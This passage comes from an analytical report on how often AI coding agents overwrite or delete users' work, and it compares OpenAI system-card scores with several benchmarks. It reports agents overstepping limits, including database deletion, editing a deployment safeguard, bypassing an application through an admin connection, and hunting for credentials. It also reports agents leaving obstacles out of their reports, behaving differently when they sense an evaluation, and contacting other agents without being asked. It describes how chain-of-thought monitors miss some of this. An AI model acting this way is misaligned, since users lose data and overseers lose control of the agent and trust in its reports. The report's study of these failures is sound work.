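Better communication between agents also has a drawback for developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats unrequested contact between independent agents as a possible alignment problem, after agents coordinated in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In difficult hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and about contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in Codex communicate with each other, but its published measurements don't cover this. Training an agent not to contact a stranger's agent during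 a hacking test, which exceeds its task, might also discourage it from warning a colleague's agent about `invoice_total()`, which is the kind of communication that was lacking in the two benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### OpenAI's training with a simulated user

Of the developers in these sources, OpenAI has published the most about training a model to leave other people's edits alone. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.2-Codex with the simulated user described earlier. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI kept this method and added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

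OpenAI measures the result with a score for "destructive action avoidance", where 1 is best. The test covers whether the model preserves changes made by the user and avoids destructive actions. The scores below come from three of OpenAI's system cards:

| Model | GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, December 2025 | GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
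| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.73 |

Scores rose substantially between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, but it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from training with the simulated user. GPT-5.2-Codex, which had this training, scored only 0.01 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The addendum doesn't explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the small gain is weak evidence either way. The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also introduced the extra instructions.

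According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI evaluated and deployed earlier models with additional prompting to prevent overwrites. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without such cautious prompting, partly to make them more autonomous. The older scores therefore measure how the earlier models behave with those warnings. A user who runs one of them in a harness without the warnings may get a more destructive agent than its score suggests.

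This is one reason not to read the table as a single series in which OpenAI's models fell from 0.90 to 0.83. The description of the test has changed too. In the GPT-5.6 card, the test involves user changes and data that testers adversarially insert into the workspace, and the model has to complete a task without overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 in one card and 0.88 in the other, which could reflect a changed test, different prompting or a newer snapshot of the model. Comparisons within one column are safer. None of the three cards gives a margin of error for these scores, so a difference of one or two hundredths means little.

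In the July column, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.88. OpenAI fairly describes Sol's score as slightly lower. But if the scores are the share of test runs each model passed, Sol failed in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol failed about 40% more often.

### Leaving the user's work alone and still finishing the task

An agent can score perfectly on avoidance by doing nothing, so the GPT-5.6 card adds a combined score, which counts only runs in which the model completed the task correctly and overwrote nothing it should have kept. Sol and GPT-5.5 both reached 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Together with the avoidance scores, these results imply that GPT-5.5 completed the task in 50% of the runs in which it avoided such overwriting, and Sol in 53%. Sol's higher completion rate in those runs roughly offset its lower avoidance score, but that doesn't help a user who loses the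 only copy of an afternoon's work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the model must undo its own work at the end of a long task while leaving a simulated user's changes in place. OpenAI notes that destructive actions can be particularly common when an agent has to revert or clean up files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing.

In the web shop, the agent might have edited twelve files over several hours, and the colleague three of the same files, when the user says "undo what you did". `git reset --hard` would remove all the agent's changes and all of hers. To undo only its own changes, the agent has to tell them apart from hers, which is the attribution problem again. By then, the session is long enough for compaction to have removed many of the agent's early edits from the conversation.

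| Model | User work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

OpenAI doesn't define the two scores exactly. "User work preserved" apparently counts cases where the user's changes survived, and "perfect reversion" counts cases where the agent also removed all of its own changes and nothing else. The second score is lower for every model, as it must be if this reading is right.

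GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the standard avoidance test but worse on both of these measures. A model may therefore learn to leave alone a conflicting edit it encounters, but still wipe out the user's work when told to clean up after a long session. The second test is more relevant for a team that wants to know whether "clean up the repo" is a safe request.

GPT-5.4 kept the user's work in about half the cases but rarely reverted its own changes perfectly, so it often left some of them behind or damaged something else. GPT-5.5 kept the user's work only slightly more often, but when it did, it nearly always reverted its own changes correctly. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on this kind of task, with simulated user work to protect, but it still failed to keep the user's work intact in 43% of cases. OpenAI describes the tests as challenging, and the failure rate in everyday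 use should be much lower.

OpenAI has changed what it reports for the GPT-6 family, and the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card give no overwrite score for Astra or the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They do include a test of computer and browser tasks in workplace applications such as email, project management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to confuse the model. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the models also had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, neither took any destructive actions.

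That is encouraging, but deleting the wrong item in a sales program is a different mistake from overwriting a colleague's unfinished code. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed in 2.9% of cases on this test but 17% on the overwrite test. Astra's zero failures on this test therefore don't show how it would behave when `billing.py` changes while it is working.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A conflicting edit is one such obstacle. If the agent restores an old version of `billing.py` to get past the colleague's change and doesn't report it, she may not find out until her editor has closed and the undo history is gone.

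## How often agents do damage, and whether ignorance is the cause

One explanation for the damage agents do is that they lack information. The other is that they act without checking, or knowingly cross a limit. For example, an agent that overwrites a colleague's discount rule may not have known the rule was there, or it may have seen the rule and removed it because it was in the way. Benchmarks usually count overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user authorized, and either explanation can account for it.

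If ignorance is the cause, supplying the missing information should help. Suppose the user of the web shop's agent adds a sentence to the request saying that `dump_old/` holds the only current backup. Ignorance was the problem if the agent would delete the directory without that sentence but leaves it alone with it, and not if it deletes the directory either way.

This test can't show whether the agent lacked access to the information or just didn't check. The extra sentence would save the backup even if the agent could have looked at the file dates itself. A second test puts the same sentence in a README file inside the directory, where the agent will find it only if it looks.

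| Why the agent does damage | If the fact is in the request | If the agent has to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| It had no way to find out | Damage stops | Damage stops |
| It could have found out but didn't check | Damage stops | Damage continues |
| It knew and went ahead | Damage continues | Damage continues |

The fact an agent is missing may be about the system (this is the only copy) or about permission (the user doesn't want ignored files deleted), and the agent can know one without the other.

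### Acting without reading

SWE-Misbehavior, the benchmark by Do and colleagues, contains 7,400 tasks in which an agent writes code, manages files, or runs and tests functions. Its 11 measures cover four kinds of coding error, four kinds of file error (wrongly creating, reading, changing or deleting files), altering the environment, wasting resources, and failing the task. The researchers ran ten combinations of agent and model on about 1,000 tasks each. Three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno) each used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, while Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

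Their most striking figure is that agents failed to read dependencies correctly in up to 98.5% of cases. It comes from one combination, Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks that involved running or testing a function. The measure also counts reading too much: a language model acting as judge flags a run if the agent skipped a file on a prepared list or opened files beyond the list without need. Comparing it with the failure rate on the same tasks shows how little it reveals about ignorance:

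| Agent and model | Flagged for what it read | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | 0.5% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 51.0% | 11.5% |

Agno completed almost none of its tasks, which was a more serious problem than its reading habits. Claude Code completed nearly every task, yet the judge flagged almost three quarters of its runs. In those runs, it either read more than it needed or did the task without reading some of the files on the list.

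Other headline rates also include minor faults. The 50.5% for "unintended modification of user inputs" comes from code-writing tasks and is how often the agent altered the text describing a function. That is a nuisance, but much less serious than deleting a backup.

The deletion results are more relevant. In the file-management tasks, agents deleted at least one file they shouldn't have in 3.5% to 24% of runs, depending on the combination. In one type of task, the researchers moved a stray file into a package, and the agent had to find and remove it. The stray file's imports were broken, so checking them would have identified it. Do and colleagues found that agents skipped this check and removed the wrong file, which puts these failures in the middle row of the first table.

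They also argue that the misbehaviors are failures of action control, in which agents misuse their tools, rather than failures of knowledge that better prompting could fix. To support this, they compare several remedies using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was a set of written rules, such as inspecting the relevant files first. Another was a set of five specialized tools, one of which can change only a single function. Their own system, CODE-KIT, selects the rules and tools that suit each task.

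| Remedy | Average misbehavior, smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% |

CODE-KIT thus reduced the average by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. With the Qwen model, the reductions were 12% and 32%.

These improvements are useful, but they don't rule out ignorance as the cause. The written rules told agents to be careful without giving them any of the facts they lacked, so the rules' failure doesn't show how agents would act with those facts. Two of the five tools do supply facts. One lists the files that call a function, and the other lists the local modules a file depends on. For smolagents, more than two fifths of CODE-KIT's improvement came from the reading measure.

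On that measure, the rules alone did better than the tools alone in smolagents. The share of flagged runs fell from 52% to 39% with the rules and to 44% with the tools. So prompting changed what agents read, but task failures rose from 32% to 44% with the rules.

CODE-KIT had less effect on wrongful deletions, which fell from 3.3% to 2.5% in smolagents and from 7.0% to 4.4% in OpenHands. OpenHands could still change files through its ordinary editor and shell. All the models in the benchmark date from 2025, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current agents.

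### What happens when the user states the limit

*Overeager Coding Agents* comes closer to the test of supplying information, although the information concerns permission. The benchmark has 500 ordinary requests, each with at least one trap, such as a valuable file that looks like rubbish. The researchers ran four agents with six models, about 7,500 runs in all, with the agents' permission prompts turned off. In a separate experiment, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. The table shows how often Claude Code overreached:

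| Model in Claude Code | Limit stated | Limit left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Agents that knew the limit mostly kept to it. The researchers see this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent can follow the paragraph stating the limit without inferring what the user would want. A user who wants to keep a backup benefits in either case.

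The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In the larger benchmark, where the wording, the files and other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the paragraph was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

A much newer model responded to a stated limit in the same way. OpenAI's system card describes simulated cybersecurity exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra. The model went out of bounds on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In OpenAI's own tests in workplace applications, a policy on when to ask the user first lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4%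 to 3.0%.

These results fit OpenAI's explanation that its models tend to assume an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. They may also explain why the written rules in SWE-Misbehavior achieved so little. "Inspect relevant files" is a general instruction to be careful, whereas a scope paragraph or a confirmation policy specifies which actions need permission.

A rule such as "don't delete ignored files" can also make up for a missing fact about the system, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and the agent has to follow it. Replit's agent was under an explicit freeze and deleted the database anyway.

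The best-known overall rate comes from *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four agents with each of five models on ordinary requests, running each of the 20 pairs 500 times. The agents overreached in 1,951 of the 10,000 runs (19.51%). The rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

Qu and colleagues make clear that the 19.51% is not an estimate of how often agents overreach in normal work. SNARE directs part of each pair's runs toward kinds of scenario that have already caused trouble, and it adds details that nudge the agent toward overreach. It also counts as overreach any file added or deleted without the user asking, even if the user would have accepted the change.

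A comparison with *Overeager Coding Agents*, which has several of the same authors, shows how much depends on the measurement. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model in every case, the rates were:

| Agent | *Overeager Coding Agents* | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |

In both benchmarks, the agent software accounts for more of the variation than the model does, but OpenHands looks far safer than Claude Code in one and far more dangerous in the other. Qu and colleagues suggest that SNARE's higher rates come partly from counting stray file changes and partly from steering runs toward trouble.

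SNARE also doesn't settle whether ignorance is to blame. Its scenarios range from explicit permission to explicit prohibition, and the 19.51% combines them. In one example, the user asks for a database migration and tells the agent to reuse the existing configuration. All four agents opened a file with the live database's credentials and copied them into a script or another file. They knew what the file contained because they had read it, but they may not have known that the user would object, since the instruction to reuse the existing configuration didn't clearly warn them.

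### When the agent already has the evidence

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied agents that do have the relevant facts. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts from 102 software repairs that an agent could normally attempt and adds one of twelve obstacles, such as a read-only source folder. Six of the obstacles make the repair impossible without outside help. For each run, the researchers marked the step at which the tool output had shown that the agent needed outside help. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, across 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

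They ran every task twice, once with basic tools and once with an additional tool for handing the problem to a person. The results for the six obstacles that require outside help were:

| | Basic tools | With the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gathered enough evidence to stop | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average number of tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up their budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
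| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included trying to read protected credentials and disabling tests. With the basic tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18.0% of these runs, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents saw almost the same evidence of the obstacle in both columns, and at almost the same step, between the seventh and the eighth on average. Only their behavior afterward differed. Ignorance of the obstacle therefore can't explain the difference, which makes this the best evidence for the view that conduct is to blame. The handoff tool's instructions did add information about permission, because they told the agent it could stop and ask for help. But even with the basic tools, the agent could end the task by reporting that it had not verified its work.

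Chen and colleagues also tested a reminder on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the handoff tool. When the tool output matched a known failure pattern, the harness repeated the errors and asked the model to review what it could still do. The share of blocked runs in which the model asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The model had already seen everything in the reminder, so a fact can be in the conversation without influencing what the agent does next. Such an agent behaves like one that never checked, even though its log shows that it did.

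Three features of the study limit what it can say about damage:

- The researchers' rules decide when the evidence is sufficient. A model may have received the evidence without working out what it meant.
- Most of the extra tool calls only wasted time. Unsafe requests were much rarer, and they count even if the system refused them.
- Every obstacle that requires outside help produces an error message. The shop's only backup produces none, so an agent can delete it without ever reaching the point at which ImpasseBench starts to judge its conduct.

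The third limitation also affects the finding that every detected unsafe request came after the agent had sufficient evidence. An agent tries a workaround only after something blocks it, so workarounds tend to come late in a run.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 cover destructive actions, and its research found that one of its models internally registers such actions as transgressive. This suggests that agents sometimes proceed despite a warning sign, not because they see nothing unusual in what they are doing. It is weaker evidence about whether they know what they will destroy, because a model could register "force-delete" as transgressive based on the kind of command alone, without knowing that a particular directory holds the only backup.

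Anthropic also found in 2026 that Claude discounted evidence that it was on the real internet, which doesn't fully fit either view. The UK AI Security Institute reports in OpenAI's card that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they acted out of bounds. Such a model has a false belief, as the ignorance view predicts, but it also has evidence against that belief. More evidence might not help if the model explains that away too. In the web shop, an agent could read last night's date on the dump and still decide that the repository must be a test copy.

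### Rates in ordinary use

Benchmarks place agents in situations where mistakes are likely. To estimate how agents behave in everyday work, OpenAI simulates how a new model would have continued its employees' past coding tasks. An automatic monitor then grades any misaligned behavior by severity. Level 3 covers actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

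The GPT-5.6 card shows Sol's level-3 rates only in a chart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and thezvi's *GPT-5.6* both put the longest bar at about 0.25%, or 1 task in 400. According to thezvi, that bar is for circumventing restrictions, so it isn't the rate for deletions. OpenAI calls the absolute rates low.

thezvi disputes that 1 in 400 is low and considers it a kind of lower bound, since users sometimes don't find out what happened. That reason doesn't quite fit, because the monitor does the counting and doesn't depend on users' complaints. The monitor has its own blind spot, though. It judges misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting, and thezvi objects that this mostly catches models whose reasoning looks guilty.

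The objection matters for the question of ignorance because an agent that deletes `dump_old/` believing it holds old exports will write reasoning that shows no sign of wrongdoing. The monitor might still flag the agent for carelessness, which OpenAI includes in its description of misalignment, but it would have little evidence. The simulation is therefore much better at finding agents that knowingly exceeded a limit than agents that didn't know the limit existed.

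For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the counts. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious flags. The counts are small, so if the flags are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. Astra is very probably better by this measure, but "half as many" is only approximate. Sol's 0.135% isn't comparable with the earlier 0.25%, because the tasks differ and OpenAI has changed the categories it tracks.

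Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better because it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, though it can't account for awareness that a model doesn't write down. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the behavior that made the PocketOS deletion possible.

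OpenAI describes four of Astra's serious cases, and none looks like simple ignorance. In one, the user asked for emergency changes and a deployment straight from an unreviewed branch. The deployment script allowed production releases only from `main`, so Astra added an exception to the script and attempted the release. In another, Astra had to add test users to a staging workspace. When the application refused, Astra used an administrative connection to write the users directly into the database.

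Even in the deployment case, permission is not entirely clear, because the user had asked for a release from an unreviewed branch and Astra may have read that as permission to change the safeguard. Astra lacked information that the user could have given in one sentence, but it still failed to ask.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The published rates run from well under 0.1% to more than 60%:

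| Source | Situation | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, test of respecting warnings | The agent has just met a barrier | Any attempt to get around it | 64% for Sol, 19% for Astra |
| SNARE | Runs steered toward trouble | A trap, or any unrequested added or deleted file | 4.8% to 57.2% |
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | A trap in every task, permission prompts off | A trap | 0.2% to 27.7% |
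| ImpasseBench, basic tools | A task the agent can't finish alone | An unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% |
| OpenAI, simulated internal use | Ordinary coding tasks | A serious flag | 0.135% for Sol, 0.063% for Astra |

For Astra, the rate in the warnings test is about 300 times the rate of serious flags in simulated use. Both can be correct, because they answer different questions. A rough formula connects them:

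rate of serious violations = share of tasks with a barrier × share of barriers the agent crosses × share of crossings that are serious

If 2% of ordinary tasks contain a barrier, Astra crosses 19% of those barriers, as in the warnings test, and one crossing in six is serious, then 0.063% of tasks involve a serious crossing, the same rate as in the simulation. The 2% and the one in six are invented to make the numbers match, so the calculation shows only that the two results can be consistent.

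The measured rate of misbehavior depends as much on what counts as misbehavior as on the situation. OpenAI notes that its warnings test mainly covers low-stakes cases. The rate for ordinary tasks is tiny when the monitor's minor flags are excluded, but the monitor flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of those tasks. That is close to the 19% in the warnings test, although the behaviors differ, since the minor flags include things like overstating confidence.

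Differences in safeguards widen the gap further. The warnings test ran without system-level controls, and OpenAI thinks many of these would plausibly have stopped the workarounds. *Overeager Coding Agents* turned permission prompts off. In the simulation, by contrast, the models ran in Codex's normal harness with its usual instructions.

A test designed to provoke failures produces enough of them to compare two models or two remedies, but a team can't use it to predict how many accidents to expect. The simulated rate is a better starting point, though OpenAI warns that its internal traffic isn't a direct measure of safety elsewhere. If Astra's 0.063% applied elsewhere, a developer who gave it 20 tasks a day would see a serious violation about once in 80 working days, and a company running 10,000 tasks a day would see about six every day.

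### What the two views leave unexplained

The agents' conduct is clearly part of the cause. In ImpasseBench, agents had the evidence and continued anyway, and in OpenAI's examples, Astra encountered a safeguard and changed it. Missing information about permission is also part of the cause, since stating a limit sharply reduced overreach in several tests.

It is much less clear how often agents do damage because they lack a fact about the system. The most direct evidence comes from the clinic appointment task described earlier, where Claude Opus 5 nearly always succeeded when it was shown the new location but almost never when it had to look the location up. In the first table, this is the case of an agent that could have found out but didn't check. But this is only one task, and the same model did recheck in another.

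The large benchmarks can't fill this gap because they need violations that a program or a judge can recognize. This favors traps the researchers planted and restrictions the agent can see. Monitoring of ordinary use relies heavily on what the model wrote, which won't mention a danger it never considered. Ignorance may be rare in this evidence because it is rare in practice, or because these methods seldom catch it.

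A better experiment would test agents on four versions of a task like the web shop's cleanup request. In the first, the user would tell the agent that `dump_old/` holds the only backup. In the second, this information would be in a README in the directory, and in the third, nothing in the workspace would reveal it. In the fourth, the user would forbid deleting ignored files. If the agent deleted the directory about as often with the README as with no information, most of its failures would come from not looking. If it deleted the directory even when the user had identified the backup, better information would not be enough to prevent the deletion. None of the four benchmarks makes this comparison.

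## Gathering context before acting

Most of the facts that would prevent an accident in the web shop are a command or two away. The agent can get them from text that the harness supplies, from a map or index of the code, or by exploring the workspace itself. Every method has a blind spot:

| Method | What the agent provides | What it gets back | Effort | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git status from the harness | Nothing | Branch, changed files, recent commits | None, but the text takes up space in every request | Ignored files, and changes since startup |
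| Instruction file | Nothing | Rules and descriptions that people wrote | As above | Whatever nobody wrote down or updated |
| Repository map | Nothing, or the files it is working on | The most widely used files and functions | Parsing the code; often about 1,000 tokens | Data, and programs outside the repository |
| Embedding search | A question in ordinary words | The passages closest in meaning | Building an index and keeping it current | Can't show that something is absent |
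| Text search | Exact characters | Every match in the files it covers | Usually seconds | Other spellings, and files it skips |
| `git log` and `git blame` | A path | Who committed what, when and often why | One command | Ignored files, and who made uncommitted changes |
| Workflow files | An event, such as a push | The jobs it would start | Reading a few short files | Settings and services outside the repository |
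| Tests | The code | Pass or fail | Seconds to many minutes | Anything no test covers |
| Lists of processes, mounts and scheduled jobs | Nothing | What the machine is running, has attached and will run later | One command each | Other machines, and often other users' jobs |
| Cloud resource lists | A login | Disks, databases and snapshots | A request for each service or region | Whatever the login can't reach |

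Some ways of gathering context take so little effort that an agent can use them routinely. Willison likes to start a session by telling the agent to look at recent changes, which makes it run `git log` and see what people have been working on.

Exploring can also change the workspace. If the agent runs the shop's export script to find out what it does, the script may replace last night's dump, and a test suite may write to a shared database. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends running such checks on a copy where possible and inspecting the important files again afterward.

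### Maps and search

A repository map is a short outline of the code that lists the most important functions and classes in each file. Aider, an open-source coding agent, builds one from the files that Git tracks. It records which file defines each name and which files use it, then ranks the files with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Each file repeatedly passes most of its score (typically 85%) to the files whose functions it uses, and the rest is split equally among all files.

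Suppose `checkout.py` and `reminders.py` both call functions in `billing.py`, which calls one in `money.py`. `money.py` calls nothing, so its score goes equally to all four files. The scores settle at 41% for `money.py`, 34% for `billing.py` and 12.5% for each of the other two. Aider gives extra weight to files and names that have come up in the conversation. It then divides each file's score among the functions and classes the file uses, and includes as many of the top entries as fit in its budget. `dump_old/` would not appear on this map, because Git ignores it and it defines no functions.

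Text search looks for the characters the agent typed. Embedding search, also called semantic search, converts the question and each passage of code into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then returns the passages closest to the question. A search for "where do we round invoices?" can therefore find a function that doesn't contain the word "round".

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced much of embedding search's large benchmark lead over text search to how the benchmarks were set up. When text search ranked whole files instead of fragments, the lead on carefully written issue descriptions fell from 0.121 to 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1. On developers' own pull-request descriptions, the lead was between 0.059 and 0.125. Text search matched or beat embedding search once a language model had added likely function names and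 error terms to the query, which is roughly what an agent does when it chooses its own search terms. Merging the two result lists worked better than either method alone.

One test with a complete agent measured the share of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files. Changing the search tool changed that share by only about 4 percentage points. Across four setups with three different models, the share ranged from 3% to 30%.

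Other results favor embedding search more clearly. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) reports that small models trained to search find the right files more reliably with embedding search than with text search, though results for individual functions were mixed. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding search with a subagent that searched the text and reported back. Embedding search answered 65.2% of questions about the code correctly, while the subagent answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. Some of the accuracy gap may come from what the subagents left out of their reports rather than from the search method.

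These studies measure whether an agent finds relevant code, but before deleting something, an agent has to find out whether anything uses it. Embedding search can't show that, because it returns a fixed number of the nearest passages, whether or not they are relevant. A text search for `dump_old` returns every match in the files it covers, but it misses a script that builds the path from two variables.

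### Instruction files

Someone at the web shop could write "`dump_old/` holds the newest backup" in AGENTS.md, and every later session in the repository would start with that fact. It is less clear whether instruction files help in general.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The table compares runs with a file to runs without one:

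| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| A language model | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | New tasks | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. The agents followed the instructions, using the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Most of the files described how the repository was organized, but they did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

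*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) contrasts this result with a study by Lulla and colleagues, in which instruction files shortened agents' running time. Khatri tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks and found no effect on success for either. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, because Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The near misses Khatri inspected came from design and implementation mistakes, not from missing facts about the repository.

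A smaller finding from Khatri is more relevant to the web shop. In one repository, the instruction file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. This rests on only a few tasks, but it shows how a warning can change what an agent does without changing whether it succeeds. A warning about `dump_old/` could save the company's database and leave the success rate unchanged, because the agent would have fixed the invoice bug either way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a file can make an agent avoid a directory without affecting its final score.

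### When the instructions are out of date

Suppose AGENTS.md contains the line "`dump_old/` holds old exports; delete it if you need space", which was accurate until somebody redirected the nightly export to that directory.

Instruction files often contain outdated lines. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites work by Treude and Baltes, whose checker flagged instruction files in 23.0% of 356 repositories for referring to code that no longer existed. The checker probably misses lines like the one about `dump_old/`, because the directory still exists and only its use has changed.

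In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when an instruction file contradicts the code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, for example `print` instead of `logging`. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of the choices they had to make. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

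Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, which Claude Code introduces with "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". The code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text planted in a web page can't take control of an agent. A file date from `ls` is also tool output, so an agent might see last night's date on the dump and still act on the line in AGENTS.md.

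When the user's instruction file included a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% and the rewrites stopped. However, the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. When a team is halfway through switching conventions, its file is ahead of its code, and the same instruction would lead agents to follow the old convention. The instruction also covers only conventions in code, not what a directory is for.

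Xu and Wu's distinction between rules and descriptions is useful in other settings too. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit", but it can check a description such as "`dump_old/` holds old exports" before relying on it.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three instruction-file lines that had become wrong in real repositories. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. The most harmful line gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. They piped the output through a second command to shorten it, so the harness reported success although no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

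The agents nearly always recovered within a few steps, and they fixed the bug as often as they did with the corrected line. But in the 133 runs where they used an outdated path, they mentioned the problem in only 21 final reports and never corrected the file, so the next agent would encounter the same problem.

Another of the three lines gave the wrong location for a piece of code, but it had no effect in 84 runs because the tasks never required that code. An outdated line matters when the task involves what it describes, as "clean up the repo" involves `dump_old/`. A wrong test path also produces an error message, while a wrongful deletion does not.

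### Reading more before editing

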